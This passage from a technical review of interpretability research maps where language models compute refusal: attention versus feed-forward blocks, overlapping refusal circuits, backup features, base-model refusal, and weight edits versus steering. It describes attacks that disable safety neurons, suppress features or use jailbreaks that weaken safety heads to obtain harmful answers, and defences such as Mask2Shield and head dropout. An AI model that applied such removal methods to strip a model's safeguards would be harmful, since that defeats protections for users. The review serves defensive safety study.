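In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, although less well in the middle. Selective feed-forward writing was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the first token of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was still 13.94, so strong writing there doesn't require reasoning.

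This timing partly reflects the measure used. RES compares tokens that open an answer, and neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is a likely next token halfway through a chain of thought. A low score there means the model isn't about to open a refusal, but whether it will eventually refuse may already be settled.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that the reasoning trace sometimes determines whether a model refuses. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five reasoning traces and then five answers from each trace. Answers that shared a trace agreed much more often than answers to the same prompt in general. On many of the prompts they selected because the trace mattered most, its first sentence largely determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would refuse. One opening could lead to refusal in all 15 continuations, while another with nearly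 the same meaning led to compliance in almost all of them. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

Yin and colleagues found that refusal scores drop just before the answer, though Qwen3's thinking models show little or no drop. The drop looks like the opposite of this jump in writing, but their probe measures how closely a state resembles those that precede a refusal, and that resemblance can be high well before the model starts to write a refusal.

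Refusal can also build up over many tokens. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Its feed-forward blocks consist of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 for a single forward pass raised the probability of a refusal token at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the output. Adding it at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones.

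### Which stage fails in over-refusal

Wrongful refusal could start at either stage. Weng and colleagues gave each prompt a recognition score based on the attention probes and a writing score based on the feed-forward blocks. XSTest prompts that a model wrongly refused scored higher on both, on average, than those it answered, but their recognition scores were still below those of harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless requests lie closer to the harmless group, which is compatible with this result because a request can look more dangerous than most harmless requests and still look less dangerous than a harmful one.

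They then used the scores to decide whether to add a reminder to a prompt, and whether the reminder should stress safety, helpfulness or both. Across eight models, the average of three error rates was 38.1% with recognition scores alone, 35.0% with writing scores alone and 30.3% with both. The two kinds of score therefore carry partly different information, so a single edit site is less likely to fix every wrongful refusal.

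### What each measure favours

The logit lens reads a mid-network state as if it were the final one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this assumes the state is already in the format the output matrix expects. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) calls it well established that this assumption often fails in early layers. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), the lens predicted the next token correctly 5.0% of the time at layer 3 of a 12-layer model, compared with 11.7% for a version with a trained correction for each layer. Both reached 39.0% at the last layer.

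Each writing score is the difference in RES between successive states, so the scores for all blocks sum to the total change in RES from the first layer to the last. However, the scores can misattribute that change among the blocks. If a middle block writes a refusal signal that the output matrix can't decode, and a late block turns it into "Sorry", the late block gets all the credit.

Weng and colleagues tried three other vocabularies on three models. Feed-forward writing exceeded attention writing in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and vocabulary, including those with the original vocabulary. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a few chosen words, but every vocabulary passes through the same output matrix, so the test can't rule out a bias towards late layers.

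The lens, which reads updates through the vocabulary, can also miss attention's contribution. Kompella and Mahajan applied it to a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found almost no contribution from attention. A gradient method, which also estimates effects through later blocks, showed an attention block opposing refusal as strongly as the main feed-forward block supported it (−10.2 and +10.2).

Projecting updates onto a mid-network refusal direction has the opposite bias, since later blocks get no credit at all. It also changes the balance between attention and feed-forward blocks. In the toy model, the difference in means after both updates is $(3, 1.5)$. Attention supplies $(3, 0)$ of this and the feed-forward block supplies $(0, 1.5)$, so their shares along the direction are

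$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+1.5^2} = 80\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1.5^2}{3^2+1.5^2} = 20\%.$$

The writing scores for the same two updates came entirely from the feed-forward block, with none from attention. Siu and colleagues call attention dominant, and much of their apparent conflict with Weng and colleagues could come from this difference in measurement.

### The reported locations side by side

| Study | What it measured | Components singled out | Where |
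|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, recognition | Probe accuracy on each update | Attention | Strongest advantage in early layers |
| Weng and colleagues, writing | Change in refusal-token scores | Feed-forward blocks | Mostly the last quarter, with chat templates |
| Weng and colleagues, restoration | How much of an attention effect later blocks carry | Feed-forward blocks | Middle to about three-quarters of the way through |
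| Siu and colleagues | Contribution to a mid-network direction, and the effect of suppressing it | Attention for the largest contributions, feed-forward for most selected blocks | About an eighth to halfway |
| Son and colleagues | Projection onto two kinds of refusal direction | A small share of heads, and feed-forward blocks | Feed-forward effects clearest in late layers |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Gradient effect on refusing against complying | Feed-forward output projections | Layers 1–6 and the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B |
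| Herring and colleagues | Activation on harmful minus harmless prompts | Feed-forward neurons | Mostly near the end |
| Liu and colleagues | Activation change times effect on refusal tokens | Feed-forward neurons | Last seven of 36 layers in Qwen3-4B |
| Zhou and colleagues | Change in next-token probabilities without a head | Attention heads | Top head in an early layer of Llama 2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Head output along a refusal direction | Attention heads | Middle and upper layers of Llama 2 |
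| *When Thinking Backfires* | Attention to an empty reasoning section | Attention heads | Lower layers |
| Arora and colleagues | Effect of returning weights to base values | Attention value weights overrepresented | Second quarter of an 8B model |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Gradient effect on a refusal token | Feed-forward for refusal, attention against | Last layer of Sarvam-30B |

Many of these results are compatible. Scores tied to the first refusal token tend to be highest for late feed-forward blocks, while gradient scores can also be high for early units. Attention can supply most of the information about harm even if feed-forward blocks write most of the refusal signal.

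Two methods that identify the same layer may still identify different units within it. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), editing neuron rows chosen by their attribution scores made models refuse requests involving hate and crime, but editing random rows from the same layers did not.

Models also differ in how early refusal is determined. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used patching to place this point before layer 16 in a Llama model and at or after layer 16 in OLMo. Even in Llama, patching in harmful content at layer 16 still increased refusal, so refusal was not completely determined by then. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that a probe could detect harmfulness well at layer 16 (AUC 0.946), but on a few prompts, running or skipping a single later layer reversed the outcome.

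It is also unclear which layers post-training changes most. Weng and colleagues report that late blocks write more after training, which seems to conflict with the weights that Arora and colleagues found in the second quarter of the network. Late blocks could write more simply because their input from earlier blocks has changed. The identical-text control also reduces the conflict, since the strongest writing in Llama-3.1-8B then came from just past the middle of the network. But this doesn't explain why the weight search favoured attention value matrices, when attention writing changed much less.

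The role of late attention is also an open question. In instruct models, Weng and colleagues found slightly more selective attention writing against refusal than towards it, by a ratio of 1.20. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that the last attention block opposed refusal almost as strongly as the last feed-forward block supported it. Halving that attention block's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by only 9%. Doubling the output of the feed-forward block that wrote the refusal more than doubled perplexity and degraded the replies, though they tested this on only six prompts.

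## Is there one location or many?

Repeated searches for the mechanism behind refusal can find different circuits in the same model. Yu and colleagues repeated their mask search on a single checkpoint of Llama-3-8B (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) and report that each resulting circuit could produce refusals on its own, but the average Jaccard overlap between circuits was only 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their members. A published list of refusal units may therefore be one of many that would work. Anyone editing a model would want to know whether the other lists are backups, different samples of one mechanism, or noise.

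### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two searches each select a fraction $p$ of $N$ units at random. On average they have $p^2N$ units in common and together cover $2pN - p^2N$, so the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The Llama-3-8B circuit that Yu and colleagues report has a density of 0.74%, which gives a chance level of about 0.004. Their value of 0.26 is about 70 times that, but still far below 1. The same formula gives the chance level for other studies.

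| Sets compared | Density | Overlap by chance | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, separate searches of one checkpoint | 0.74% | 0.004 | 0.26 |
| Yu and colleagues, successive checkpoints, each search starting from the last mask | 0.74% | 0.004 | 0.78–0.98 |
| *C-ΔΘ*, masks for different kinds of harm | 20% | 0.11 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Siu and colleagues, reruns with ties broken at random | 29–48% | 0.17–0.32 | 0.66–0.88 |
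| Herring and colleagues, base and instruct versions of a model | 0.05–0.15% | under 0.001 | 0.04–0.08 |

The formula treats every unit as equally likely to be selected. Repeated searches that favour the same layers or matrices will overlap more, even if they choose at random within them. If the searches by Yu and colleagues selected only from the same tenth of the rows, the chance level would rise to about 0.04, still well below 0.26.

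This correction could matter much more for *C-ΔΘ*. In Llama-3.1-8B, its masks for crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content have an average overlap of 0.571, which means that two categories share about 73% of their selected units on average. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on one largely shared subnetwork rather than five separate mechanisms.

But the mask is dense in only seven of the 31 layers searched. Suppose each category's mask contains 80% of the units in those seven layers and 2.5% of the units elsewhere, or 20% overall. Two masks with units chosen at random within each layer would then overlap by 0.57, as much as the real ones do. If the masks contained 60% of the units in the dense layers and 8.3% elsewhere, the overlap would be 0.28. The categories might therefore share layers more than particular units. It would also help to know how much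 two masks for the *same* category overlap when they come from different prompts, but Kasliwal and colleagues report results from a single random seed.

Their edits for one category also affect other categories. An edit targeting crime raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench requests about sexual content from 67.5% to 97.5%. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but an edit that made the model more likely to refuse any request would have the same effect.

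### Ten sets and one mechanism

A single mechanism can produce partially overlapping sets of sufficient blocks. Suppose five blocks each add 2 along the refusal direction on a harmful prompt, and the model refuses when the total reaches 6. Any three blocks are then enough, which gives ten sufficient sets. Two different sets share either one block or two, so their overlap (shared blocks divided by distinct blocks across both sets) is 0.2 or 0.5. The two blocks outside a set add only 4, so they can't produce a refusal by themselves.

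Yu and colleagues found this pattern. Each circuit produced refusals on its own, the rest of the model did not, and the circuits partly overlapped. But the example produces the same pattern with a single mechanism, a sum, and no backup. If Llama had contained a complete spare circuit outside the one they removed, the rest of the model should have kept refusing.

The search may also be noisy. For the main Llama circuit, Yu and colleagues used only 100 prompts. Every row started with a soft value of 0.55, and at their learning rate the 50 updates could hardly have raised any row above 0.67. The cut-off of about 0.62 therefore separates rows within a narrow band, and a different prompt order could move many rows across it. If the repeated searches used similar settings, longer searches might agree more with each other.

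By contrast, the high overlaps between successive checkpoints overstate how similar the circuits are, because a search that starts from an old mask tends to stay near it. These overlaps fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints of refusal training, and the base model's circuit overlapped with later ones by about 0.60. Yu and colleagues interpret this as gradual drift in the refusal circuit. But the base circuit and the later ones resemble each other more than circuits from separate searches of an unchanged model do, so the starting point must explain much of the similarity. Repeating such a search on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much drift the search itself adds.

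### What the left-out blocks do

Siu and colleagues tested the blocks that their search had discarded. Suppressing only those blocks weakened refusal by 1.6% of the full effect in Gemma-2-2B, 3.3% in Phi-4-Mini, 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. In the last two models, the discarded sets contain about two and a half times as many blocks as the selected ones, so the average discarded block matters much less than the average selected one.

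They suggest that Mistral and Qwen encode refusal more redundantly, but "redundantly" seems to be the wrong word for this result. If the selected blocks were a complete backup for the discarded ones, suppressing the discarded ones would have had no effect. The effect was partial, as it would be if the blocks' contributions were summed. In the five-block example, removing two blocks leaves a total of 6, just enough for the model to refuse. On a less blatant prompt, where each block adds 1.8, removing two leaves 5.4, and the model complies.

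Another result from Siu and colleagues is evidence against the blocks being simple backups for one another. When they suppressed their whole starting set except for one block, refusal stayed about as weak as before, whichever block they spared. In these four models, refusal seems to need contributions from several blocks at once, and these contributions are spread more widely in Qwen than in Gemma.

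### Features that wake up

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of backups. They used sparse autoencoders to search the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for learned features that refusal depends on. For each harmful prompt, they looked for a small set of features whose suppression changed the outcome. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features changed nothing in Llama and affected only five prompts in Gemma.

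Many of the features that Prakash and colleagues listed, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma, were inactive on prompts where they supposedly mattered. Suppressing an inactive feature should do nothing, but leaving these features out made a large difference. Among the prompts where suppressing the full set had overcome refusal, suppressing only the active features failed to do so on about two-fifths in Llama and nearly two-thirds in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues infer that suppressing the active features lets the inactive ones switch on and take over, which an earlier paper named the hydra effect.

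The case is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every text. The model's internal state at that marker can't depend on the user's request, because the request comes later and attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. These features therefore can't be a second detector of harm. Suppression may instead have disturbed a fixed state that later tokens depend on. In Gemma, the features became active on a wide range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for the largest share, at 16%.

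Prakash and colleagues also amplified these features at the opening marker when the prompts were ordinary questions. Gemma's output first described meditation as "a serious and potentially harmful practice" and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it. Llama produced broken sentences containing the word "no". The features can therefore push Gemma towards refusal even from a position that carries no information about the request.

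Suppressing a second list of features, found by modelling how features interact, was enough by itself to overcome refusal on 89% of the prompts tested in Llama but only 3% in Gemma. In Llama, this also switched off some of the active features on the first list and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%, so the two lists are not independent. They look more like successive steps in one process, where suppressing either would have a similar effect.

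These counts depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A different dictionary might divide the same backup into more or fewer features.

### Do base models already have a refusal circuit?

Yu and colleagues conclude that a weak refusal circuit exists before any refusal training. Herring and colleagues, who tested something quite different, conclude that base models have similar neurons in their late layers but that these neurons start to control refusal only after fine-tuning.

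| | Yu and colleagues | Herring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Eight Llama and Qwen models, 1 to 72 billion parameters |
| Prompt format | Chat template, at least during the search | Apparently the bare question |
| Refusals before any change | 35–61% | 2–35% |
| Basis for selection | Refusing when isolated, complying when removed | Different activation on harmful and harmless prompts |
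| Units selected | About 1% of feed-forward rows | 0.1% of neurons, mostly late |

Qwen-2.5-7B refused 61% of HarmBench prompts in one study and 20% of JailbreakBench prompts in the other. The studies used different prompts and different rules for counting refusals, but the prompt format probably explains much of the gap. With a chat template, a base model is continuing a conversation with an assistant, and assistants in its training text sometimes refuse. A bare question can be continued in many other ways. For example, one of the base models that Herring and colleagues tested responded to a question about picking locks by repeating it.

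Low starting rates also leave little room for a drop. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, refused only 2% of the prompts. Suppressing the refusal neurons still reduced refusals in seven of the eight base models. The drop was clearest in the two largest, from 12.1% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 35.4% to 21.2% in Qwen2.5-72B. Averaged over all eight, refusals fell by a third, compared with about three-quarters in the matching test on instruct models. With about 100 prompts per model, the individual drops are only just large enough to distinguish from chance, but they look more like a weak version of the instruct result than like no effect.

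The evidence from Yu and colleagues has a different weakness, because the mask training rewarded the same two outcomes that the tests measured. Success on new prompts shows that the selected rows can produce refusals, but not that the base model normally uses them as a unit.

The two groups also seem to disagree about how much of the circuit survives fine-tuning. The 0.60 overlap between the base circuit and later ones means that they share about 75% of their members. But Herring and colleagues found that only 17 of the top 200 refusal neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, and 28 of 200 in Qwen2.5-3B, were the same in the base and instruct versions. They conclude that fine-tuning replaces individual neurons with others in the same layers.

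Differences in how the comparisons were made could explain most of this gap. The 0.60 comes from an early stage of one fine-tuning run, where each search started from the previous one's result. The neuron lists come from separate searches of models before and after full post-training. They also seem to rest on only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, so a second list from the same model might not have matched the first very well. The turnover isn't specific to refusal either. The lists for naming capital cities shared 14.5% and 29% of their neurons, and those for subject-verb agreement shared 19.5% and 12%.

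So the results don't really contradict each other. Base models can already refuse when the format calls for it, and post-training makes refusal stronger and more dependable. This fits the finding by Weng and colleagues that post-training mainly strengthens the writing of refusal. Running both searches on the same base model, with and without a chat template, could settle the remaining question of whether the late neurons found by one search belong to the circuit found by the other.

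### Training refusal to survive damage

If refusal depends on a small set of units, anyone who has the weights can disable them. One defence is to train the model to refuse without those units. *Mask2Shield*, from July 2026, first uses probes to select feed-forward activations that help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training then alternates between two kinds of example within each update:

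1. On a harmful prompt, the method sets the selected activations to zero for the first 50 tokens of the reply and trains the model to refuse anyway.
2. On a harmless prompt, it hides nothing and trains the model to match the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original.

The combined loss is

$$L = 5\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{activations hidden}) + 0.5\,L_{\text{match}}(\text{nothing hidden}).$$

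All the weights stay trainable, but while an activation is fixed at zero, changing the weights that produce it can't affect the output, so they get no gradient from that part of the refusal loss. The model has to learn to refuse through its other units. In the five-block example, hiding three blocks leaves a total of 4, so training would have to raise the other two blocks from 2 to 3 each to reach the threshold of 6. With all five blocks working again, the total is 12, up from 10. This makes refusal harder to remove, but the model may also refuse borderline harmless requests more readily, which the harmless half of the loss is meant to prevent.

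The main test simulates an attacker who searches for safety neurons again after the defensive training and disables any that are found. Across ten models, this attack got harmful answers to between 80 and 279 of 313 prompts from the original versions, and to between 1 and 44 from the versions trained with *Mask2Shield*. With SafeNeuron, a method that freezes the known safety neurons and trains the rest of the model, the attack succeeded on between 20 and 270 prompts. SafeNeuron did better than *Mask2Shield* only on Gemma-7B, where the attack succeeded on 23 prompts compared with 30.

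These results are good evidence that training can make refusal less dependent on a small set of neurons. A second attack, which selects and removes units differently, also became much less effective on the four models tested. In another test on Llama-3.2-1B, attack success stayed below 6% however many neurons the attack removed. The model kept refusing for as long as it could write coherently, and with 10% of the neurons removed it produced no usable text.

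The training used only 600 pairs of prompts and usually took less than an hour on one GPU. Its effect on other abilities varied, with GSM8K accuracy rising from 73.6% to 79.4% in Qwen2.5-7B but falling from 33.2% to 26.5% in Gemma-7B. The evidence on over-refusal is weak, because the only check is a count of refusal phrases in replies to 100 maths questions, which hardly resemble the requests that models wrongly refuse.

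The defence is also designed to resist only the removal of neurons. Its designers say they did not test it against interventions on the residual stream. New refusal neurons could all write along the same direction as the old ones, in which case refusal would have many locations in the weights but still pass through a single direction in the residual stream.

Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to attention. They found that several kinds of jailbreak prompt weaken the combined output of Llama-2's eight highest-scoring safety heads along the refusal direction, and that different jailbreaks weaken different heads. If more heads contributed to refusal, a prompt that bypassed a few of them should do less damage. Their training method, attention head-level dropout, randomly switches off some heads on each pass and scales up the others to keep the expected total the same. At a dropout rate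 of 20%, for example, it multiplies each remaining head's output by 1.25.

They report that the trained models kept refusing after losing more heads, resisted several common jailbreaks better, and remained about as useful on other tasks. However, random dropout is a gentler test than removing a chosen set. If three heads carried most of the refusal signal, a 20% dropout rate would remove all three on only 0.8% of passes, so the model would rarely have to refuse without any of them. *Mask2Shield* removes its whole selected set at the start of every harmful training reply.

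Spreading refusal across more units would also make some later edits harder. If a developer weakened a few columns to reduce over-refusal, other units might compensate, and the developer would then have to edit many more units.

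## Does finding the location first make a better edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that first locating the weights responsible for factual knowledge did not lead to better edits. The experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model got right, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the undisturbed internal state in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

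$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the noise cuts it to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward output projection so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tested whether edits worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects for the edited fact, as they should if locating the fact helps. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

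Tracing predicted edit success poorly partly because the edits were easy. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But the pattern also held for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. Tracing helped most when the editing task copied the tracing setup, including its noise, but even then it accounted for only about 3% more of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Tracing finds where the information is during a run, which need not be the best place to change it.

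### When random locations work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They replicated a method that uses probes to select 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads, then adds vectors to them to make the model more truthful. With vectors computed from average activations, editing these heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16.

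Training the edits by gradient descent mostly removed the chosen heads' advantage. Random sets of heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. Five of 24 randomly drawn heads were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. So trained edits can work in many places, though a crude edit may still need a good location. The evidence comes from one model and one set of questions, and selecting heads by a causal score instead of probe accuracy might have found better ones.

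*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar result for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular information. In a controlled experiment, researchers accurately identified the component they had planted, but doing so didn't predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights also depended on the training objective and the kind of information.

A location found before training can also go out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits while fine-tuning all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found that the important components changed even on tasks the models already did well. They argue that a mask chosen beforehand may freeze components that training would have come to use. Attention changed more than the feed-forward blocks, so this may be somewhat less of a problem for feed-forward edits.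 However, their measure adds up changes over all connections, so attention may also score higher because it has more of them. None of their tasks involved refusal, and an edit doesn't have to change the same components that unrestricted training would.

These results show that a successful trained edit is weak evidence that its location matters, unless the same training fails or does worse elsewhere. Location can still matter to refusal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, editing rows chosen by attribution worked, while editing random rows from the same layers did not.

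### C-Δθ against steering

Kasliwal and colleagues tested C-Δθ on six instruct models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They edited each model separately for each of five categories (crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content) and tested each of the 30 edits on 500 prompts from its category and 500 harmless ones.

Some of the "harmful" prompts are not harmful in the ordinary sense. The published examples include requests for three words about feeling unwell and three terms that define a court verdict. In the health and legal categories, a higher refusal rate partly means the model now avoids a whole topic, which many developers would count as over-refusal.

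The simplest baseline was activation steering, which adds a refusal vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Steered models refused 39–92% of harmful prompts but also 22–68% of harmless ones. This baseline is weak because the vector was built from harmless instructions followed by refusing or complying openings, so it encodes how a reply begins and nothing about harm. Steering also used one strength per model for all five categories, whereas each C-Δθ edit had its own strength.

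Conditional steering is a better comparison. It adds the vector only when the model's internal state on the prompt is similar enough to a second vector that represents the category. Averaged over the five categories, the results for two models were:

| Model | Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Conditional steering | 58.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | C-Δθ | 65.0% | 5.6% |
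| Gemma-3-4B | Conditional steering | 62.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | C-Δθ | 69.0% | 5.6% |

C-Δθ is clearly better on Gemma, but on Llama it refuses more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The steering settings for Llama came from the paper that introduced conditional steering, while Kasliwal and colleagues had to search for settings for the other models, so tuning may explain part of the difference. On Llama-3.2-1B, conditional steering for crime refused 65.4% of harmful prompts and 48.6% of harmless ones, exactly the same as steering without a condition, so the condition apparently applied steering to every prompt.

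C-Δθ therefore seems competitive with steering, but steering differs from a weight edit in too many ways for this comparison to show whether finding the columns first helped.

### The same matrices without the mask

Two controls come closer to answering that question. One trains the output projections without a mask, and the other uses a mask of the same size that selects the *lowest*-scoring columns. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

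| Model and category | Unmodified | No mask | Lowest-scoring | Highest-scoring (C-Δθ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 83.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
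| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 79.8 / 2.8 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, hate | 64.6 / 0.4 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 87.0 / 0.6 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 62.6 / 26.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 27.2 / 8.2 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 70.6 / 3.2 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

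On Llama, editing the highest-scoring columns made the model refuse harmful prompts more often than editing the lowest-scoring ones, by an average of 20.3 points. On Gemma the gap was only 3.6 points. For health advice on Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring columns produced more refusals of harmful prompts, but it also made the model refuse 26.4% of harmless ones.

The large gap on Llama is hard to interpret because editing the lowest-scoring columns also caused less over-refusal (1.3% on average, against 5.6% for the high-scoring columns). Kasliwal and colleagues used the same strength for both masks. A stronger edit to the lowest-scoring columns might have raised both its numbers, so the gap could mean only that the high-scoring columns have more effect per unit of strength.

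Three rows avoid this problem because over-refusal happens to be identical. In those rows, refusal is higher with the highest-scoring columns by 9.0 points (Llama, hate), 11.0 points (Gemma, crime) and 3.6 points (Gemma, sexual). With 500 prompts, the 3.6-point difference could easily be chance. I put more weight on these rows than on the 20-point average, and they suggest a real but moderate benefit.

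Even this benefit may not come from the particular columns. The Llama mask is dense in a few early layers and the last one, so the control mask, made of the lowest-scoring columns, must lie mostly in other layers. The control therefore changes both the layers and the columns. It also uses the worst columns by score, whereas the natural alternative to a search is a random choice. A better control would use random columns, with the same number in each layer as the Llama mask, but the paper doesn't include one.

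Results were mixed when masked edits were compared with unmasked ones. For crime on Llama-3.1-8B, the mask cut over-refusal from 15.4% to 2.6% and lowered refusal of harmful requests by only 2.4 percentage points. For sexual content on the same model, the two edits were nearly equal in refusing harmful requests, but the unmasked edit had about half the over-refusal. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the masked edit was better on both measures in at least eight, and the unmasked edit was at least as good on both in three. In most of the others, each edit was better on one measure.

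Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the mask, since both edits change the same family of matrices. But the training also differed. The unmasked edit used LoRA and made 25 passes over about 4,000 examples, while the masked edit trained the selected weights directly and made eight passes over 700 prompts. Either difference could affect over-refusal.

They also tried an unrestricted edit, using LoRA on every linear matrix, and describe it as uniformly worse at matched harmful refusal. Their results for Gemma-3-4B don't support this. At a strength of 1.0, the unrestricted edit for sexual content refused 83.0% of harmful prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% for C-Δθ. The headline comparison uses a strength of 1.5 in every category, and at that strength over-refusal for sexual content is 32.2%.

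The unrestricted edit seems harder to control. Increasing its strength from 1.0 to 1.5 raised over-refusal for health advice from 4.2% to 40.2%. A finer search between those strengths might have found a usable setting.

All of these results come from a single random seed, and they may vary considerably between runs. For crime on Llama-3.2-3B, the main results give refusal rates of 67.0% on harmful prompts and 10.8% on harmless ones, while an appendix gives 81.2% and 1.4% for an edit to the same model and category. The two edits may have used different settings, but they differ by more than most of the masked and unmasked versions differ from each other.

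### Spillover between categories

The crime edit also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more requests about sexual content. The table shows the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model refused after each of the five edits.

| Requests about | Unmodified | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
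| Hate and related topics | 76.2% | 95.0% | 86.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Health advice | 50.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Legal advice and related topics | 65.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sexual content and related topics | 67.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Every edit raised refusals in every category. The hate edit was actually the *least* effective of the five on requests about hate. In the same table for Gemma-3-4B, the matching edit was the best one only for sexual content. (Some groups are tiny. The health group has ten requests, so one reply moves it by ten points.)

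Whether this reflects a shared mechanism or a general tendency to refuse more, the edits only separate harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones. A developer probably won't be able to use this method to stop a model from giving legal advice while keeping it willing to discuss medicine.

The merged edits point the same way. The procedure for combining two categories averages the changes where the masks overlap and halves them where only one mask applies. Since an edit is zero outside its own mask, both rules amount to

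$$\Delta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{2}.$$

Each edit therefore enters the merge at half strength. Merging the crime and hate edits on Llama-3.2-3B barely changed refusals of crime prompts (80.6%, against 81.2% for the crime edit alone), perhaps because the hate edit made up for much of the lost effect. But merging the sexual content and health advice edits on the same model cut refusals of sexual prompts from 51.8% to 32.6%.

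The over-refusal figures also need some caution, because they may not cover harmless prompts that sound harmful. The one published example of a harmless prompt asks for three adjectives that describe a day, which nobody expects a model to refuse, and the paper reports no results on XSTest. An edited model that refuses 3% of ordinary instructions could refuse a much larger share of questions like how to kill a Python process.

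### What the edits cost

The effects on general ability were mostly small. Across the five edits to Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU changed by at most one point and GSM8K by at most 1.2. The sexual-content edit caused the 8.5-point drop on IFEval mentioned earlier. The health and legal edits each lowered that score by 5.0 points, and the other two changed it by less than a point. On Gemma-3-4B, IFEval hardly changed and GSM8K fell by up to 2.5 points.

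Gemma-2-9B's MMLU scores rose by as much as 7.6 points after editing, which is unlikely to be a real improvement. The unmodified model scored only 33.4% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so the scoring probably failed to parse many of its answers.

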